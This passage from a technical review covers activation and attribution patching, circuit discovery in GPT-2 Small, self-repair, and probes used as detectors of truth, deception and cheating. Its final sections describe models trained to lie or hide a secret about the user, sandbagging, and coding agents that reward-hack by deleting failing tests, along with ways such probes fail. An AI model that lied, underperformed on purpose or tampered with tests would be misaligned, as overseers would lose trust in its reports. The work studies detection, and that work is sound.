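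The choice of metric can make attribution patching useless. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. Before any patch, it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets an estimate of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They estimated the effects of connections between components and, in a small model that completes Python documentation, compared the estimates with real patches. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effect. Yet the estimates were better, averaged over three tasks, than a slower method based on real patches at identifying the connections in circuits that people had found by hand. Those circuits are imperfect, but the result suggests that the estimates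 can be useful for choosing candidates even when their sizes are wrong.

Researchers have since tried to find out where the error comes from. Layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream, was an obvious suspect, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not make the estimates more accurate. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error comes from the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the effect is

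$$\Delta = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

and the middle term is cheap enough to compute and add. Another approach, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, integrates gradients instead of relying on one.

The estimates' accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots ($r = 0.089$). Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for one kind of input change, but the real effect was negative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists whether the straight-line approximation is adequate as an open problem, which its tests resolve only partly.

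### Faults in the code

A coding mistake in a patching experiment may produce a plausible number instead of an error message. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then patched the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run. In LLaMA-2 13B the average recovery was about 0. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was around 1 or higher at every layer, including the first, and it reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín traced this to a misaligned layer index: the code numbered the saved activations differently from the layers that received them, so every patch inserted an almost final residual-stream state. Marín excluded the model.

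If the two runs share every token except the last, a correct patch at that token makes the rest of the computation identical to the right-answer run, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. Marín is therefore wrong to treat recovery at every layer as proof of a fault in this design. An average of 1.38 does suggest an error, but the scores near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B also need explaining, because they should be 1 too. I would not rely on Marín's conclusion that no single layer accounts for the difference.

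In an earlier version of Marín's code, the functions that saved activations and those that inserted them could also silently trigger each other, and the program sometimes returned "not a number" without stopping.

*Refit the Probe* describes an error in which a researcher trains a probe on one set of activations and then intervenes on another. In Mamba, each block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Saving only the returned stream therefore gives activations that are one block behind. The relative difference between the returned stream and the sum was 0.31 in the middle of the model and more than 0.90 at either end. In Pythia, the standard software option for saving activations returns the last one after a final normalisation, while an intervention on the last block changes the stream before that normalisation. One of the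 study's own comparisons, at the last layer of Pythia-160M, had this fault. The paper's remedy is to use the same code for reading and writing activations.

A quick way to check for such faults is to patch a run with its own saved activations. The output should not change, and if it does, the code is probably reading from one place and writing to another.

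## Tracing a behaviour to particular heads, 2021–2026

A patch can show that a head matters to an answer without showing what the head does. From 2021, researchers tried to work out what heads do by splitting them into simpler parts and following their outputs through the model. They were looking for circuits, small sets of components and connections that each carry out one behaviour.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

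An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that these matrices act only in pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

The QK part determines which positions the head reads from, because the attention weights depend on the query-key product $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$. The OV part determines what the head writes.

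What a head writes therefore depends on the token it reads from, while the current token affects only how much it reads. Suppose a head in a one-layer model reads from "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. It reads from "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it must also make the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

In a model with more than one layer, a head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and now reaches "Harry" again, an induction head raises the score of "Potter". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token's identity to the next position. The position of "Potter" then contains information about "Harry", which matches the induction head's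 query at the second "Harry". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers.

### Direct logit attribution and normalisation

The full formula for direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head adds directly to a token's logit, includes the normalisation that the model applies to the stream just before $W_U$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give it for a model that uses RMSNorm, a common type. For the token $t$ and the final position $n$:

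$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = \frac{\text{head}_h\, G\, W_U[:,t]}{\sigma(x_n)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions in the stream, and $G$ holds a learned scale for each one. With $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the intact run, the contributions of all the components add up to the logit. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, including the head's own output, so removing the head changes $\sigma$ and rescales every other contribution, even if the later components' outputs stay the same. The formula gives the head's share of the logit in the intact model, which may differ from the change in the logit when the head is removed.

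### Path patching

Direct logit attribution finds the heads that write to the answer, but not the heads they depend on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find those. It changes only what a head sends to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a different one, and save the activations.
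2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output taken from the different prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

If the answer changes a lot, the receiver relies on that head. The researcher can then make that head the next receiver and work backwards towards the input.

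### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The activations they patched in came from the same sentences with three unrelated names.

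Wang and colleagues started at the output, where three heads did the most to raise "Mary" above "John". In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, noise disrupted the attention of these same heads. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix and converted the output to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

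A name mover could copy "John" just as well, so something must steer its attention to "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads that do this. They read from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first one. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the sentence's subject.

To find out whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared, Wang and colleagues patched the heads that feed them. Changing the position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the signal passed on is mostly a location in the text.

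The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Reads from the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Reads from the word after the first "John" and signals the same position |
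| S-inhibition | "to" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Induction heads usually raise the score of the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, but in this circuit other heads unexpectedly use their output as a pointer.

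### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit $C$ against the full model $M$ using $F$, the average logit difference that remains after ablating every head outside a given set. They used mean ablation, averaging each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names.

A circuit $C$ is faithful if it performs about as well as the model $M$. Here $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. The test left all the MLPs running, however, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The result therefore shows that these 26 heads are nearly enough when all the MLPs are still running.

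Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

The gap was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use.

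Minimality requires every head to matter in at least one setting. For each head $v$, this means finding a set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ important, as measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. Removing each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a list of heads is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score is also highly sensitive to how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, including whether they ablate whole heads or the connections between them. A different ablation can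 even reverse the ranking of two methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, reports several checks.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. After Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

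### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the model and works from the output back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt. ACDC permanently removes the connection if this moves the model's predictions further from the original predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

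"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested its method, ACDC, on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its results depended on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

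Newer methods estimate the effects from gradients, as attribution patching does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one of them, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs and scores all the components together. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

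### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for any they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. Such compensation is the main threat to head attribution. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Pruning studies had already found that models can lose many heads with little effect on performance, but these three heads had been doing most of the copying.

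Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit. Removing the head would lower the logit by 2 if the rest of the model stayed the same. Instead, the logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$ logits, so the rest of the model has made up for 75% of the head's contribution. Someone who looked only at the ablation would think the head was a quarter as important as its direct effect suggests.

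Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

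They also found a second kind of repair, in which some late MLPs that lower the score of the model's top answer lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The balance between them shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs accounted for almost all of the response.

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads still showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

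Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads. If $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma'$ after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, which makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ greater than 1. Suppose the ratio is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5. Rescaling the original logit adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation alone offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they capped extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough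 indication.

They think circuits can still be found despite self-repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if ablation understates their effects. Borderline heads are harder to identify reliably, since self-repair may hide some and not others. They advise against ablating with zeros, which disturbs the normalisation most, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed or using path patching.

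### Copy suppression

The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, which had made them look like a flaw. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score as the next word, which helps the model predict "war".

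For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's QK weights gave their highest score to the token the model was about to predict. For 84.7%, the token the head read from was among the ten that its OV weights lowered most. With everything except these two operations deleted, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. These results are much stronger evidence for a head's function than an attention pattern or a single ablation, because they cover general text and come from the weights as well as the behaviour.

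Copy suppression also produces self-repair. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads lower its score less because there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops.

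*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the same two responses in another model, Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one at a time increased the backup response and reduced copy suppression almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so those backup heads must also respond to indirect signals.

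Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair never recruits anything new. They changed a signal by degrees instead of deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two possible answers, and at −1 it points to the wrong one. Within that range, a later component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

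$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

The straight line is good evidence that these components don't suddenly switch on when the signal disappears, but it doesn't show that each of them was opposing the signal beforehand. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 once the signal is gone, as an idle backup would. Three of the ten heads also did not fit, so copy suppression and similar mechanisms probably explain a large part of self-repair but not all of it.

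### Finding the backups

An idle backup head has almost no effect in the intact model, so ablating heads one at a time will miss it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the eight backup name movers. They scored each ranking of 141 heads by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

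Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60. The best of the gradient methods applied to the intact model reached 0.67. Gong and colleagues then removed the three name movers and ablated each remaining head again, but ranking heads by these new effects alone scored only 0.76, because some heads matter whether or not the name movers are there. What worked was to rank heads by how much their effect grew:

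$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the name movers removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with them present})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far ablating the head $u$ moves the model's output. This scored 0.94. Holding the normalisation fixed raised it to 0.98, so the backups' response is not just a side effect of rescaling.

The test favours the method somewhat, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by what happened after they removed the name movers. But Gong and colleagues also checked whether the selected heads cause the repair. They removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

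A researcher has to supply the main heads before using the method, and its results are weaker elsewhere. The scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Controls for a patching result

Copying activations from one prompt to another may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the proposed circuit. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, controlled for this in several ways. The task was to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as "dog sky dog", after seeing examples of the rule. With no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the rule 1% of the time. When Wessel copied in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten examples, accuracy rose to 56%. Patching random heads from outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%, so the improvement depended on which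 heads were patched.

The patch might still have carried the answer instead of the rule. To test this, Wessel patched only the heads thought to carry the rule, using activations from donor prompts that used the same rule with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, given one example, accuracy was 83% whether the donor's tokens matched or differed. In Gemma, donors with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of matching donors, so some of what those heads carry is specific to the tokens.

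Wessel added a single vector, built from the circuit's heads, to prompts without examples. Accuracy rose to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. When Wessel also disabled the heads that retrieve the final token, accuracy fell to 13%, which suggests that the vector supplies the rule and the later heads still have to apply it.

Random heads are an easy control to beat, because most heads barely affect any given task. For a harder control, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the model's output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their method ranked the backup heads with an AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

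## Probes as detectors of truth, deception and cheating, 2022–2026

Most early probing studies tried to explain what a model computes. From 2022, researchers also trained probes to detect false statements, deceptive replies and code that cheats on its tests. A detector has to classify new cases correctly, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works. As long as deceptive replies always come with some side effect in the activations, a probe that detects only the side effect will still catch them. But it would fail on new data where one occurred without the other, and its score would not show what the model knows or believes.

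### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false, without telling the probe which answers are right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Answer each question both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the activation at the last token of each.
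2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, but the second term penalises that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one.

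Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The wrong answers may not have caused that drop, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were lying.

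### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, where 50% is the minimum because accuracy is scored under whichever interpretation of the probe's outputs does better. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect the negation, which satisfies the loss almost perfectly because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it. Subtracting each group's mean activation should have prevented this but did not.

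They argue that more consistency rules would exclude some wrong properties but would not come close to isolating truth, since "true and commonly believed" can obey the laws of probability too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also found settings in which unsupervised methods such as CCS pick out a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

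Training probes on labelled statements did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. The probe correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, though its training data did not cover that topic. It correctly classified only 37–41% of the negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as one would expect if it largely ignored the "not". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53–60%.

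### Moving a statement from false to true

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler statements and included negations in training. A probe can do well on "The city of Paris is in France" by detecting that "Paris" and "France" go together, but this fails on "The city of Paris is not in France". Training on both kinds of sentence made the probes generalise better. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

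The truth probes might still have been detecting only how likely the text was. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. On some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than likelihood.

They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They took the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and added it at the end of a false statement that the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect like the recovery score in activation patching, but with the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE in place of the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.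 For the reverse test, they subtracted $\theta$ from true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with statements about Spanish words, they found:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

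The two truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict how strongly a direction would affect the model. The direction for likely text detected truth poorly overall but still had a large effect, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the probable ones. The experiment gives good evidence that the truth direction influences the label, but it doesn't cleanly separate truth from plausibility. It also doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it isn't asked for a label.

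Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later addressed the negation problem in *Truth is Universal*, which reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

### When a probe's output counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate predictions that play no part in what the model does.

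Following Harding, they require three things before a pattern of activations counts as representing a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the pattern carries the information. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is some evidence that the model uses it. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher needs statements that the model gets wrong, to check whether the probe's output matches the model's mistake. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, so their data can hardly show misrepresentation.

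Someone who only wants to catch false statements can use any signal that predicts them, but they then need to test the detector on the kinds of falsehood it will be used to catch.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used a probe to try to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed in both cases by the same sentence opening, for example "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each sentence so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

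Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUC for ranking deceptive replies above honest ones averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 when prompts openly told the model to lie, but 0.374 when pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, so in that case it usually ranked the honest reply as more deceptive. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that honest and deceptive replies are easy to separate within a single dataset, but that the differences a probe learns there may not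 carry over to other datasets.

The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best of these probes for each dataset averaged 0.797, but the researchers picked each one after seeing the results, so part of the gain may be luck. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

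Discarding part of what a probe has learned can also help it detect deception in settings unlike its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on role-play had an AUC of 0.706 on one insider-trading test. Restricting it to directions selected by interpreting what they encode raised the AUC to 0.881. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

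Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Detecting obedience instead of honesty

A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest may learn something about following instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having models answer factual questions both as the usual assistant and while role-playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as the assistant, even if it suited the character.

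At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score well just by recognising the prompt. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for instance, the model's two possible replies were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B were:

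| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

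The low scores with a character prompt are ambiguous, because a probe could be tracking what the character believes. That explanation does not apply to the arithmetic test, on which all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. The remaining probe scored 0.000 on a different test.

The last probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with the correct answer still labelled as true. This separated truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its role-play score, at least 0.900 in all three models, is better evidence that it generalises. But other misleading cues probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

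### Models trained to lie

Prompted lies are easy to collect, but a model might also learn to lie during training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* found that linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer from models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

A model trained to say something false isn't necessarily lying, as it may have come to believe the statement or just learned to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of belief in the 13 models they trained. Some assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. These models mentioned the assumption in their written reasoning, and one used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On tasks like these, which differed from those in training, the models with a secret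 about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in a newer one.

Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and their own, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
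|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75, meaning they ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy seems to come from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would trigger an alarm. The Goldowsky-Dill probe also did little better than chance when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the gender secret. It seems to detect this kind of lie poorly in either case. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline.

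Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all their detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable.

They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors can help an audit even if they track something that merely accompanies lying, and the "strong hope" is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. The results leave the weak hope plausible, but the strong hope is still far from being met.

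### Catching code that cheats

A coding agent that passes its tests by deleting the one that fails, instead of fixing the program, is reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a monitor on activations from two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on ordinary data and one on examples of reward hacking. It then applied the monitor to models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. A monitor trained this way may learn to recognise the fine-tuning, because the labels record which model wrote each reply, not whether the reply cheated.

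Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and labelled each one separately. A second language model judged most of them. An attempt counted as a shortcut even if it failed, because an agent that deletes one test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. They compared honest attempts and shortcuts on the same problem so that the monitor would not just learn which problems tend to lead to cheating.

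Their best monitor, which combined activations with features of the finished files, had an average AUC of 0.997. It is hard to tell from that figure alone how much the activations add, because when the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed them, and comparing the files would reveal that. But the combination did better than any of its parts in cross-validation, and the activations are available while the agent is still writing.

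Jiang and colleagues used prompts that encouraged shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, the agent took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. At that rate, a monitor that caught every shortcut but flagged 1% of honest attempts would raise slightly more false alarms than correct ones. Using their monitor's score as a penalty in training cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, but in general a probe is not guaranteed to stay valid once a model is trained against it.

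### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which requires no claim about what the model believes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, which now run in public versions of Gemini. Gemini already computes the activations that the probes read, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt.

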